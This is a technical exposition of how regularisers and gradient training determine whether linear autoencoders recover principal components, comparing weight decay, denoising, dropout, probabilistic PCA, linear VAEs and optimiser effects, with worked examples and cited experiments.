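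Kunin and colleagues tested the product penalty. On the 20 points in 20 dimensions, they used λ = 10, which corresponds to input noise of variance 0.5. The singular vectors of the trained map W2W1 matched the principal directions up to sign, as they did under weight decay. On MNIST, they compared the singular vectors of the decoder alone, and these did not match the principal directions.

Small starting weights can hide this difference. Gradient flow with the product penalty keeps the imbalance matrix W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 constant, so a run that starts near zero ends with W1W1ᵀ ≈ W2ᵀW2. Then (W2W2ᵀ)² ≈ MMᵀ, so the small starting weights, rather than the loss, bring the decoder's left singular vectors close to the principal directions.

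### Why noise delays learning less than weight decay

Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, solved the equations of training for weights that start out aligned with the principal directions. Each direction then learns independently. Let w be the product of its encoder and decoder weights, and let the two weights start equal. On the scale used here, gradient flow gives

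dw/dt = 4w(σ² − (σ² + s²)w) (denoising),

dw/dt = 4w(σ² − λ − σ²w) (weight decay).

While w is small, it grows at the rate 4σ² under denoising at any noise level, but only at 4(σ² − λ) under weight decay. For the second direction in the box, weight decay with λ = 0.5 halves the rate.

A fair comparison gives both methods the same final factor p. Pretorius and colleagues show that this requires λ = σ²s²/(σ² + s²), or s²p, so a single noise level corresponds to a different weight decay for each direction. For the box at s² = 0.5, the matching values are 0.44, 0.33 and 0.17. With matched penalties the equations become

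dw/dt = 4σ²w(1 − w/p) and dw/dt = 4σ²pw(1 − w/p).

The learning curves have the same shape, but learning with weight decay takes 1/p times as long, which is 1.125 times for u_1 of the box, 1.5 for u_2 and 3 for u_3.

Pretorius and colleagues also claim that denoising stays faster when each method uses its own best step size. But for a single direction with equal weights, their formulas imply that the two methods are equally fast. The gradient under weight decay is p times the gradient under denoising at every point, so weight decay with a step size 1/p times as large gives exactly the same run, and the ratio of best step sizes they derive is indeed p. The advantage of denoising is more plausible with many directions. The direction of largest variance then limits the step size, and because its p is close to one, weight decay can use only a slightly larger step, which doesn't make up for its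 delay in the weak directions.

The measured curves agreed well with the predictions in experiments on 50,000 MNIST images with 256 latent units and on 30,000 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 with 512 latent units. After 5,000 passes through the data, fewer directions had reached their final values under weight decay than under denoising. However, both penalties had a strength of 0.5, which shrinks a given direction more under weight decay, so the runs did not isolate the difference in speed.

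Their simulations with unequal starting weights show the effect of the remaining symmetry. Under weight decay, the weights first reached the right product and then moved along the curve of equal products until they had the same size, whereas under denoising they stopped as soon as the product was right.

### Contractive training

A contractive autoencoder penalises the derivatives of the latent units with respect to the input, so that small changes in the input change them only a little. For a linear encoder this derivative is W1, so the penalty is γ‖W1‖². If the weights are tied, so that W1 = W2ᵀ, this equals (γ/2)(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²), which is weight decay with λ = γ/2. The trained decoder therefore recovers the principal directions up to rotation and drops those with variance below γ/2.

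If the weights are not tied, the penalty has no such effect, and neither does weight decay on only one of the two matrices. A later variant penalises the derivative of the whole reconstruction instead. In the linear case that derivative is W2W1, so this variant is equivalent to denoising, as Pretorius and colleagues note.

### Dropout on the latent units

Ordinary dropout keeps each latent unit on with probability q, independently of the others, and divides the values of the units that stay on by q. With w_i for the i-th column of the decoder and v_i for the i-th row of the encoder, the output is the sum of the terms (b_i/q)w_i(v_ix), where b_i is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The average output is W2W1x. The variance of b_i/q is (1 − q)/q, which we call μ, and the variances of independent terms add up. The expected loss is

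(1/n)‖X − W2W1X‖² + μ Σ ‖w_i‖² v_iSv_iᵀ.

Here v_iSv_iᵀ is the variance of latent unit i. Multiplying it by ‖w_i‖² gives the variance that the unit contributes to the output. If a_i is the square root of this contribution, the penalty is μ Σ a_i².

Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, derived this penalty for approximating a data matrix by a product of two factors. An autoencoder is a case of this problem in which the latent values are the second factor. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, derived the penalty for linear networks whose inputs have equal variance in every direction. Such data have no individual principal directions for an autoencoder to find. Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, removed the equal-variance restriction by absorbing S^{1/2}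 into the encoder.

The penalty is smallest when all units contribute equally. For any k numbers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ a_i² ≥ (1/k)(Σ a_i)²,

with equality only if they are all the same. The sum of the a_i is in turn at least the nuclear norm of W2W1S^{1/2}. Mianjy and colleagues prove that for every map W2W1 there are weights that reach both limits at once. At the minimum, dropout therefore amounts to the penalty (μ/k)‖W2W1S^{1/2}‖_*².

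The square makes the threshold depend on the data. If r_i is the standard deviation of the reconstruction along u_i, the loss to minimise is

Σ (σ_i − r_i)² + (μ/k)(Σ r_i)²

plus the variance of the discarded directions. The solution subtracts the same amount from every standard deviation, r_i = σ_i − t, and removes a direction if σ_i ≤ t. When ℓ directions survive, t is μ(σ_1 + … + σ_ℓ)/(k + μℓ).

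For the box with two units and q = 0.8, μ is 0.25 and t is 0.3, so the standard deviations fall from 2 and 1 to 1.7 and 0.7. If q is at most 1/3, only u_1 remains, and the two units share it equally.

How the two units share the components depends on the rotation between them. Let φ be the angle by which the units are rotated away from carrying one component each. They contribute

1.7cos²φ + 0.7sin²φ and 1.7sin²φ + 0.7cos²φ,

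and the penalty is

0.25[2.88 + 0.5cos²(2φ)].

The penalty falls from 0.845 at φ = 0 to 0.72 at 45 degrees, while the reconstruction error stays at 0.43. At 45 degrees each unit contributes 1.2. The decoder can then have the columns (0.92, 0.59, 0) and (0.92, −0.59, 0), and the correlation between the units is 0.42. Ordered recovery, at φ = 0, has the highest penalty of all rotations here. It is a saddle of the loss, and gradient descent moves away from it towards the complete mixture at 45 degrees.

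With more than two units, the condition of equal contributions usually allows a family of rotations. A unit can carry a single component u_j only if r_j equals the average of the r_i. When the variances are distinct, the r_i cannot all equal their average, so the units cannot all carry single components. Nested dropout avoids this because it treats the units differently.

One can still recover the principal directions from the decoder, but only after rescaling its columns. Multiplying w_i by a number and dividing v_i by it leaves the loss unchanged, so the columns of the trained decoder may have any lengths. At the minimum, rescaling them all to length one makes W2W2ᵀ proportional to W2W1S^{1/2}, whose eigenvectors are the principal directions, so an SVD of the rescaled decoder returns them. Without rescaling, the SVD generally gives the wrong directions, although the product W2W1 still determines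 the right ones.

For tied weights and inputs of equal variance, Mianjy and colleagues prove that every local minimum has units of equal norm, however low the dropout rate. They also prove that all local minima are global and all saddles are strict if μ is small enough. With the σ_i in place of the singular values in their problem, their bound on μ is the condition that all k components survive. For the box, it is μ < 2, or q > 1/3. In their experiments with a linear network with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the contributions became equal quickly, and faster at higher dropout rates.

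Cavazza and colleagues point out that, at a fixed dropout rate, widening the middle layer weakens the regularisation. Replacing each unit with two copies and dividing all their weights by √2 leaves the output unchanged but halves the penalty. This is why k appears in the denominator of μ/k. They correct for this by making μ proportional to k. For example, an autoencoder with four units needs q = 0.67 to have the same penalty at the minimum as one with two units and q = 0.8.

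### Probabilistic PCA

Classical PCA is a recipe for projecting data and does not say how probable any data point is. Tipping and Bishop (1999) derived it from a probability model in *Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*. The model draws k latent numbers z from a standard Gaussian distribution and produces a data point as

x = W0z + noise,

where W0 is an m × k matrix and the noise is Gaussian with variance η² in every direction. For centred data, the model's covariance matrix is W0W0ᵀ + η²I. Maximum likelihood chooses the W0 and η² under which the observed data are most probable.

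Consider a single principal direction with variance σ², to which the model assigns variance v. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood per data point is ½(ln v + σ²/v), which is lowest at v = σ². The model cannot make v smaller than η², however. If σ² > η², W0 supplies the missing variance σ² − η², and otherwise it supplies nothing. The solution is

W0 = U_k(D − η²I)^{1/2}Oᵀ,

where D contains the k leading variances and O is any rotation or reflection. The best η² is the average of the m − k discarded variances. For the box with k = 2, η² is 0.25, the columns of U_k are stretched by √3.75 and √0.75, and the model's covariance matrix equals that of the data.

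The SVD of W0 gives the principal directions, but the columns of W0 may mix them, so recovery is only up to rotation. The threshold is the same as for weight decay, with η² in place of λ. The user has to choose λ and may accidentally remove a component. Maximum likelihood instead sets η² to an average of the discarded variances, which cannot exceed σ_{k+1}², so this value never removes one of the leading k directions.

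Kunin and colleagues prove an exact correspondence. If η² = λ, multiplying the decoders at the critical points under weight decay by S^{1/2} gives the critical points of probabilistic PCA:

W0 = S^{1/2}W2.

For the box at λ = 0.5, the decoder stretches the two directions by 0.94 and 0.71. Multiplying by the standard deviations 2 and 1 gives 1.87 and 0.71, whose squares are 4 − 0.5 and 1 − 0.5. The correspondence is only between the critical points of the two objectives, which have different values elsewhere. The objectives also describe different models, since weight decay amounts to assuming Gaussian weights, while probabilistic PCA assumes Gaussian latent values.

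The model's reconstructions also match those of the autoencoder with weight decay. Given a data point x, the most probable z under the model is (W0ᵀW0 + η²I)⁻¹W0ᵀx. Reconstructing x as W0z multiplies the component of x along u_i by 1 − η²/σ_i², which is the same shrinkage that weight decay produces at λ = η².

### Linear variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder for such a probability model. For each input, the encoder outputs a distribution over latent codes instead of a single code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample of it. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-likelihood. The bound is a term for reconstruction accuracy minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard Gaussian.

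Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied the linear case. The encoder's distribution has mean W1x and a diagonal covariance matrix with entries d_1, …, d_k, which are the same for all inputs. The decoder is W2, with noise variance η². We can write the negative bound as a penalised loss by averaging over the samples, multiplying by 2η² and leaving out terms that depend only on η²:

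(1/n)‖X − W2W1X‖² + Σ d_i‖w_i‖² + η² Σ (v_iSv_iᵀ + d_i − 1 − ln d_i).

The term d_i‖w_i‖² is the error that the sampling noise in unit i causes. The last sum comes from the KL divergence. For given weights the best d_i is η²/(‖w_i‖² + η²), and substituting it leaves the penalty

η² Σ [v_iSv_iᵀ + ln(1 + ‖w_i‖²/η²)].

The first part does not change when we rotate the latent units, but the sum of the logarithms does. For two units, this sum is the logarithm of the product of the diagonal entries of I + W2ᵀW2/η². The determinant of this matrix is that product minus the square of the off-diagonal entry, and a rotation does not change the determinant. The product is therefore smallest when the off-diagonal entry is zero, which means the columns of the decoder are perpendicular. Hadamard's inequality extends this to any number of units. At the minimum, the decoder has the form U_k(D − η²I)^{1/2}Oᵀ,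 so if the variances are distinct, its columns can be perpendicular only if each is a multiple of a single principal direction.

The logarithmic penalty flattens out as a column gets longer, so one long column and one short column incur a smaller penalty than two of medium length. Dropout has the opposite effect because its penalty grows with the square of a unit's contribution, which favours units that contribute equally.

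Lucas and colleagues explain the alignment using probabilistic PCA, in which the exact distribution of z given x has covariance matrix η²(W0ᵀW0 + η²I)⁻¹. An encoder with a diagonal covariance can match this distribution only if the decoder's columns are perpendicular. Otherwise the bound stays below the log-likelihood. For the box at η² = 0.25, rotating the units by φ puts the bound ½ln(1 + 0.5625sin²(2φ)) below the log-likelihood, which is 0.22 at 45 degrees. In the units of the penalised loss, that is 0.11, compared with 0.0175 for unequal weight decay with λ = (0.1, 0.2).

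If the encoder could use any covariance matrix, the sum of the logarithms would become ln det(I + W2ᵀW2/η²), which does not change under rotation. With the best encoder, the bound would then equal the log-likelihood, and the VAE would recover the components only up to rotation, like probabilistic PCA.

The diagonal covariance does not order the units. The penalty has the same form for each unit, so swapping two units, together with their d_i, leaves the loss unchanged. Each unit represents one component, up to sign, but the strongest component may end up in any unit. Sorting the units after training by the lengths of their decoder columns restores the order.

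The term d_i‖w_i‖² is a weight decay penalty on column i of the decoder with its own strength d_i, which gives the connection with unequal weight decay that Bao and colleagues point out. At the minimum d_i is η²/σ_i², so the unit with the strongest component has the smallest penalty, as in their ordered solution. If we fixed d_1 < … < d_k in advance, the loss would order the units too. For the box with η² = 0.25 and d = (0.0625, 0.25), the wrong order would raise the loss by 0.25. But a VAE learns the d_i, so whichever unit learns u_1 also gets the small penalty. The encoder's penalty differs from ordinary weight decay because it applies to the variance of each latent unit, not the size of its weights.

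Lucas and colleagues prove that the bound adds no local maxima to those of the log-likelihood. If the columns of the decoder are not perpendicular, a small rotation brings them closer to perpendicular, which tightens the bound without changing the likelihood. They trained linear VAEs of various widths with a learned η² on 1,000 MNIST images, and the final bounds were practically the same as the maximum likelihood of probabilistic PCA. These runs used the exact formula for the bound. When they estimated it from random samples, as nonlinear networks require, training was slower and ended at 939.3 instead of 950.7.

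### Posterior collapse

VAEs often leave some latent units unused. For such a unit, the encoder outputs the standard Gaussian for every input and the decoder ignores the sample. This is called posterior collapse, and many researchers attribute it to the KL term, which is zero for a collapsed unit.

In the linear case one can calculate when it happens. Suppose that a collapsed unit begins to carry u_j, with a small decoder weight a and a small encoder weight b. To second order, the penalised loss changes by

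−2σ_j²ab + η²σ_j²b² + a².

For a given a, the best b is a/η². The loss then changes by a²(1 − σ_j²/η²), so it falls only if σ_j² > η². A unit therefore stays collapsed when every unused direction has less variance than the model's noise. For the box with η² fixed at 1.5, one of the two units collapses.

Lucas and colleagues attribute the collapse to the log-likelihood, which they say has spurious local maxima at such points. For a fixed η², though, a stable collapsed solution keeps every direction with variance above η² and is the global maximum at that noise level. It is poor only compared with what a smaller η² would allow.

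Learning η² together with the weights solves the problem in the linear case. When all weights for the box are close to zero, the best η² is the average of the three variances, 1.75. This is below the largest variance, 4, so a unit can pick up u_1. The best η² then falls to the average of the other two variances, 0.625, and the second unit can pick up u_2. This works in general because the largest of several distinct variances exceeds their average. Lucas and colleagues note that many public implementations instead fix η² at 1.

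A common remedy for collapse is to multiply the KL term by a factor β below one. The KL term already has the factor η² in the penalised loss, so for the weights this is the same as replacing η² by βη², which lowers the threshold. When η² is fixed, attributing collapse to the KL term is therefore nearly equivalent to attributing it to the noise level. Whether learning η² also prevents collapse in nonlinear VAEs is a separate question.

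### The methods compared

In the table, the factors apply to the k leading directions, μ is (1 − q)/q, and t is the amount that dropout subtracts from each standard deviation. All factors except those for denoising, nested dropout and training without a penalty are zero below their thresholds.

| Method | Penalty | Changes that leave the loss the same | Factor along u_i | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
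| No penalty | none | any invertible matrix | 1 | subspace |
| Denoising | s²‖W2W1‖² | any invertible matrix | σ_i²/(σ_i² + s²) | subspace from the decoder, directions from W2W1 |
| Weight decay | λ(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²) | rotations and reflections | 1 − λ/σ_i² | up to rotation |
| Contractive, tied weights | γ‖W1‖² | rotations and reflections | 1 − γ/(2σ_i²) | up to rotation |
| Dropout | μ Σ ‖w_i‖² v_iSv_iᵀ | rescaling units, swapping them, changing signs | 1 − t/σ_i | up to rotation, after rescaling the decoder's columns |
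| Probabilistic PCA | η²[tr(W1SW1ᵀ) + ln det(I + W2ᵀW2/η²)] | rotations and reflections | 1 − η²/σ_i² | up to rotation |
| Linear VAE, diagonal covariance | η² Σ [v_iSv_iᵀ + ln(1 + ‖w_i‖²/η²)] | swapping units, changing signs | 1 − η²/σ_i² | one component per unit, in any order |
| Unequal weight decay | Σ λ_i(‖v_i‖² + ‖w_i‖²) | changing signs | 1 − λ_i/σ_i² | ordered |
| Averaged nested dropout | errors of the shortened codes | rescaling units, changing signs | 1 | ordered |

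## How gradient training proceeds from initialisation

Consider again the autoencoder with one weight on each side, trained without a penalty from equal weights w1 = w2 = w. Gradient flow gives dw/dt = 2σ²w(1 − w²). The fraction of the input that the autoencoder reconstructs is p = w², which therefore changes at the rate

dp/dt = 4σ²p(1 − p).

This is the equation of Pretorius and colleagues without noise or a penalty. It holds for each principal direction of a larger autoencoder if the starting weights are aligned and balanced, meaning that each latent unit encodes one principal direction and decodes only to that direction, with equal weight in both steps.

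### One direction after another

The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve,

p(t) = 1/(1 + (1/p_0 − 1)e^(−4σ²t)),

where p_0 is the starting fraction. It reaches one half at t = ln(1/p_0 − 1)/(4σ²). From p_0 = 0.001, the directions of the box with variances 4, 1 and 0.25 get half way at about 0.43, 1.7 and 6.9, so training learns them in order of variance.

A smaller p_0 delays the rise of each component but does not change how long the rise takes. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ln 81/(4σ²), which is 0.27 for u_1 and 1.1 for u_2. With p_0 = 10⁻⁶ and two latent units, the loss falls from 5.25 to 1.25 by t = 1.1 and is still 1.21 at t = 2.5. It then drops to its minimum of 0.25. During the plateau, the weights are near the saddle that keeps only u_1.

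Saxe and colleagues derived solutions of this kind in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which describes long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, similar to those seen in simulations of nonlinear networks. According to a later review, *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks approximate the SVD of the correlations between inputs and outputs one mode at a time. An autoencoder's target output is its input, so these correlations form the covariance matrix and the modes are the principal components.

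With weight decay the equation becomes

dp/dt = 4p(σ²(1 − p) − λ).

The table shows how long each direction of the box takes to go from p_0 = 0.001 to half its final value, for an autoencoder with three latent units.

| Direction | Variance | No penalty | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_1 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| u_2 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| u_3 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 26 | never |

Weight decay hardly delays the strong directions, but a direction just above the threshold can take a long time to appear. At λ = 0.2, the factor on u_3 is 0.2 at the minimum but only 0.007 at t = 10, so anyone counting components at that point will find two instead of three.

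### Random starting weights

Random weights are neither aligned nor balanced. To see what they do, write a_i = W1u_i for the encoder's weights along direction i and b_i = W2ᵀu_i for the decoder's. Both are vectors with k entries. While all the weights are small, and without a penalty, gradient flow reduces to

da_i/dt = 2σ_i²b_i and db_i/dt = 2σ_i²a_i.

The sum a_i + b_i grows exponentially at the rate 2σ_i², and the difference a_i − b_i shrinks at the same rate. The encoder and decoder therefore become nearly equal along each direction as the weights grow, and the directions at first grow independently. This is why a theory for balanced weights describes small random weights fairly well. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) presents the exact solutions as solutions for small random weights.

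The narrow middle layer affects training once the first direction has grown. The box has three pairs of vectors a_i and b_i, but with k = 2 the latent space has only two perpendicular directions. The pair for u_1 reaches length one first, along a latent direction e that depends on the starting weights. The parts of a_2 and b_2 along e then shrink, while the parts perpendicular to e keep growing at the rate 2σ_2² = 2. Once u_2 occupies the second latent direction, a_3 and b_3 have no part perpendicular to both, so they decay. Because e is random, each latent unit ends up containing a mixture of u_1 and u_2.

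The order can change if a weaker direction starts far enough ahead. For u_3 to get halfway before u_2, u_2's starting fraction must be below roughly the fourth power of u_3's, which is unlikely for small random weights. But if the variances are 1.01 and 1, the required power is only 1.01, and whichever direction starts with more weight will usually grow first. If that is the weaker direction, training comes close to a saddle, and the plane must then rotate at a rate set by the eigengap.

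The calculation also assumes small starting weights. From larger ones, several directions grow at once and there may be no visible plateau.

### The imbalance between encoder and decoder

With R = (I − W2W1)S, gradient flow on the penalised loss is

dW1/dt = 2W2ᵀR − 2λW1 and dW2/dt = 2RW1ᵀ − 2λW2.

The derivatives of W1W1ᵀ and W2ᵀW2 both contain the term 2(W2ᵀRW1ᵀ + W1RᵀW2), which cancels when we subtract one from the other. The imbalance matrix C = W1W1ᵀ − W2ᵀW2 therefore satisfies

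dC/dt = −4λC, so C(t) = C(0)e^(−4λt).

Without a penalty, C stays constant, and with weight decay it may shrink only slowly. It falls tenfold every 1.15 units of time at λ = 0.5, but only every 58 units at λ = 0.01. With weak weight decay, an autoencoder for the box therefore fits the data long before its encoder and decoder are balanced.

An imbalance speeds up learning. In the autoencoder with two single weights, let q = w1w2 and c = w1² − w2². Without a penalty,

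dq/dt = 2σ²(1 − q)√(c² + 4q²).

For c = 0 and positive q, this is the logistic equation again. If c is not zero, q grows at the rate 2σ²|c| even from q = 0, so there is no plateau. Starting from w1 = 1.22 and w2 = 0, for which c = 1.5, a direction of variance 4 gets half way at time 0.05 and one of variance 1 at time 0.21. Both times are about eight times shorter than from a balanced start at p_0 = 0.001, but the weights end at w1 = 1.41 and w2 = 0.71 instead of being equal.

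For matrices, the unpenalised minima are (GU_kᵀ, U_kG⁻¹), with W1W1ᵀ = GGᵀ and W2ᵀW2 = (GGᵀ)⁻¹. If the flow reaches a minimum, then

GGᵀ − (GGᵀ)⁻¹ = C.

An eigenvalue x of GGᵀ must satisfy x − 1/x = c, where c is the corresponding eigenvalue of C, so x = f(c) with

f(c) = (c + √(c² + 4))/2.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use this result to ask whether two independently trained autoencoders represent the same inputs in the same way. If two inputs differ by z in the coordinates of the leading subspace, the squared distance between their latent codes is zᵀGᵀGz. The eigenvalues of GᵀG are the same numbers f(c), so the starting weights determine how much the autoencoder stretches squared distances. The directions of stretching depend on both the starting weights and the course of training.

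Suppose C has eigenvalues 1.5 and −1.5 for the box, so the two stretches of squared length are 2 and 0.5. In the leading plane, the corner (2, 1) is 2 away from (2, −1) and 4 away from (−2, 1). If the autoencoder stretches u_2 and compresses u_1, both distances become 2.83 in the latent space, so the two corners are equally far from the first. If it does the reverse, the distances become 1.41 and 5.66. The two autoencoders reconstruct the data equally well.

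Shi and colleagues prove that two such runs from independent random starts almost surely differ in their geometry by more than a rotation and a common scale, and that more training data does not remove this difference. Either weight decay or tied weights will remove it. Weight decay with 0 < λ < σ_k² leaves only one possible GᵀG at the minimum, with eigenvalues 1 − λ/σ_i², and tied weights force GᵀG = I. Starting from small weights keeps GᵀG close to I, because no eigenvalue of GᵀG can differ from one by more than the largest eigenvalue of C in absolute value, but it also lengthens the plateau.

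### Repeated runs

To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues trained autoencoders with four latent units on 16-dimensional Gaussian data, with variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1.5 in four directions and 0.2 in the other twelve. They trained on samples of 256, 4,096 and 65,536 points, and on the exact covariance matrix, which corresponds to unlimited data. For each training procedure, they trained 48 pairs of autoencoders at each sample size and 500 pairs on the exact covariance. Each autoencoder had its own random start and, at the finite sample sizes, its own sample.

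They compared the latent codes of 256 new points by the ten nearest neighbours of each point, by the distances divided by their mean, and by centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the inner products between all pairs of centred codes and equals one if the two sets are proportional. They also checked whether the two autoencoders had found the same subspace. They fixed the main predictions and the tolerances before the runs.

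Under gradient descent without a penalty, no pair agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size. With any one of weight decay of λ = 0.075, tied weights or starting weights of about 0.01, at least 47 of 48 pairs passed all four tests at the two larger sample sizes, and at least 488 of 500 did so with the exact covariance. With 256 points, no pair agreed on neighbours or distances under any procedure. The subspaces agreed reliably under every procedure with 4,096 or more points.

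The next table gives the results with the exact covariance. The stretch ratio is the largest eigenvalue of W1W1ᵀ divided by the smallest.

| Training | Median stretch ratio | Same neighbours (of 500) | Same distances (of 500) | Same CKA geometry (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, small steps | 4.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent in random batches | 1.19 | 164 | 12 | 322 |
| Adam in random batches | 1.54 | 13 | 0 | 172 |
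| Weight decay | 1.033 | at least 488 | at least 488 | at least 488 |

The formula for f predicts a median of 4.67 for the first row. For weight decay, the predicted ratio is (1 − 0.075/4)/(1 − 0.075/1.5) = 1.0329. These matches strongly support the theory within its own setting, though the stretch ratios were not among the predictions fixed in advance.

The first row comes from runs with a step size of 0.002, which changed C by only 0.18%. At the planned step size of 0.05, C changed by a median of 53%, because the terms that cancel in gradient flow cancel only to first order in a finite step. For two single weights without a penalty, one step of size α multiplies c by exactly 1 − 4α²r², where r = σ²(1 − w1w2). Large early errors can therefore reduce the imbalance. The lower stretch ratios under batch training and Adam are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues also cite a proof by Ziyin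 and Chuang (2025), for a related class of linear networks, that stochastic gradient descent with finite steps favours solutions that are aligned up to rotation. In the experiment this tendency was too weak to make the runs agree reliably.

Shi and colleagues predicted that, for linear autoencoders trained by gradient descent on 65,536 points, the average disagreement would fall within the 95% interval for unlimited data. For distances and CKA, it fell just outside. This is weak evidence against the theorem, because the average over 48 pairs is much noisier than the one over 500, and they had calculated beforehand that the test would pass only about 46% of the time even if the true averages were equal. When they compared runs with the same starting weights, they found no detectable difference between the two sample sizes.

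### Networks that contradicted some predictions

Shi and colleagues then trained image classifiers that ended in two linear layers. A nonlinear network turned each image into 256 features, one matrix reduced these to nine numbers, and a second matrix mapped those to nine outputs. As before, multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the outputs unchanged, so the nine intermediate numbers serve as latent units. The training sets had 25,000 or 250,000 images, and each of the three main procedures produced 96 pairs of networks for each training set size.

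With weight decay on the two linear layers and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on both neighbours and distances, as predicted. The other predictions did less well. Shi and colleagues expected neighbours to disagree without weight decay, but all 96 pairs agreed. The neighbour test was very lenient, since two networks could pass with up to 84% of their neighbours different. When training started from small weights, only 82 pairs agreed on distances, short of the 92 needed to count as reliable.

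Momentum explains much of why the small start failed. It raised the typical size of the imbalance from 0.98 to 8.59 under the ordinary start and from 0.0098 to 6.92 under the small one. Finite steps therefore do not always push a network towards balance, although they do for two single weights.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues removed this effect by following gradient flow numerically for the two linear layers while training the rest of the network with momentum. The imbalance stayed constant and still added to the disagreement between runs, but by about a fifth as much as under momentum. Even from a perfectly balanced start, only 20 of 96 pairs agreed on distances with 25,000 images and 35 with 250,000, although the prediction had been reliable agreement at both sizes.

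This is probably because autoencoders and classifiers can differ in the singular values of the product of their two layers. In an autoencoder without a penalty, the product W2W1 ends as a projection, whose non-zero singular values are all one, so balanced layers preserve distances within the leading subspace. In a classifier, the product can have any singular values. Balancing splits each of them evenly between the layers, so the intermediate distances depend on them.

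### A guarantee for gradient descent with weight decay

The flow equations also show how quickly weight decay removes the encoder weights along a direction u in which the data do not vary. Only the penalty acts on these weights, so

d(W1u)/dt = −2λW1u,

and they shrink as e^(−2λt). Suppose the box had a fourth coordinate that was always zero. At λ = 0.5 the encoder's random weights on it would fall tenfold every 2.3 units of time, and at λ = 0.01 every 115 units.

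In *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025) use this mechanism to prove a guarantee for gradient descent with finite steps and ordinary random starting weights. Their network learns to reconstruct a signal from linear measurements, where the signal always lies in an unknown low-dimensional subspace. If the measurements were the signal itself, this would be an autoencoder. The measurements must nearly preserve the lengths of signals in the subspace, so that they contain enough information for the reconstruction.

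The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the reconstruction error falls by at least a constant factor per step until it reaches a level proportional to λ. In the second, the error may fluctuate or rise slightly but stays at that order of magnitude, while weight decay removes the part of the network that responds to directions outside the data. The second phase takes a number of steps proportional to log(d)/(ηλ), where d is the network's width and η is the step size.

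Halving λ therefore halves the bound on the reconstruction error but doubles the length of the second phase. The error comes from the same shrinkage as in an autoencoder with weight decay. In one experiment, Laus and colleagues reconstructed 64-dimensional signals that lay in a 4-dimensional subspace from 32 measurements. The relative reconstruction error settled at about ten times λ, and larger values of λ removed the unwanted response faster. Their loss sums over the n data points, so their λ is n times the one used here.

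Weight decay helps when new measurements contain noise. For signals in 200 dimensions, a 5-dimensional subspace and 100 measurements, the formulas put the error due to noise at about 2.2 times the noise level with weight decay and at least 11.5 times without it. Both figures leave out unknown constants, so only the contrast between them is meaningful.

The theorem is less relevant to a narrow autoencoder than its setting suggests. It requires hidden layers much wider than the signal, whereas here k < m. It also assumes zero variance outside the subspace, so the network does not need to separate strong directions from weak ones, which is the main task of PCA. Laus and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not useful for data that are only approximately low-dimensional. Its guarantees also cover training only up to the end of the second phase, and it does not prove convergence to a global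 minimum.

### Adam and decoupled weight decay

Shi and colleagues point out that weight decay selects the same GᵀG under every optimiser that reaches a global minimum of the penalised loss. This includes Adam if the penalty is part of the loss, as in the experiments of Kunin and colleagues. The path to the minimum still depends on the optimiser, because Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

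This division depends on the choice of latent coordinates. Suppose the gradient for two latent units is (3, 1). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so both weights move equally, in proportion to (1, 1). If we rotate the latent units by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam steps in proportion to (1, −1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which differs from the original direction. Ordinary gradient descent makes the same move with or without the rotation.

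Adam's updates can therefore differ between latent units that are equivalent in the loss. In principle this could favour some rotations over others, but in the MNIST experiment of Bao and colleagues, equal weight decay did not align the units under Adam either. Adam can also change the order in which the principal directions are learned. For the box with aligned starting weights, each weight moves by roughly the step size at each update until it is close to its final value. With a step size of 0.001 and no penalty, both u_1 and u_2 would take about 1,000 steps, despite their different variances. If the principal directions lie at an angle to the axes, each weight's gradient mixes several of them, and the strong directions regain some of their speed advantage.

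The decoupled weight decay of AdamW changes the minimum too. The update for a weight w is

w ← w − α[g/(√v + ε) + δw],

where g is a running average of the weight's gradient, v a running average of the squared gradient, ε a tiny constant and δ the strength of the decay. For plain gradient descent the division is absent, and decoupled decay is the same as the usual penalty with δ = 2λ. For AdamW, suppose that g and v settle down. The weight then stops changing when

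g = −δ(√v + ε)w.

This is the condition for a minimum or other critical point of a loss in which each weight has its own penalty,

λ = ½δ(√v + ε).

If v were the same for all weights, the Landscape Theorem would apply with this λ. But when training uses all the data at every step, the gradients shrink towards zero as the run converges, and so does v. With the common choices δ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the effective λ then falls towards 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is far too small for the decoder's SVD to identify the principal directions reliably.

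In training with small batches, noise keeps the gradients from shrinking to zero, but the amount of noise varies between weights, and so does the effective penalty. The loss is then no longer invariant to rotations of the latent units, and the encoder need not end as the transpose of the decoder. The noise in the gradient of a decoder column grows with the spread of its latent unit, so the units with the strongest components would probably get the heaviest decay on their decoder weights, whereas the penalties that Bao and colleagues use to order the components are lightest for the strongest ones.

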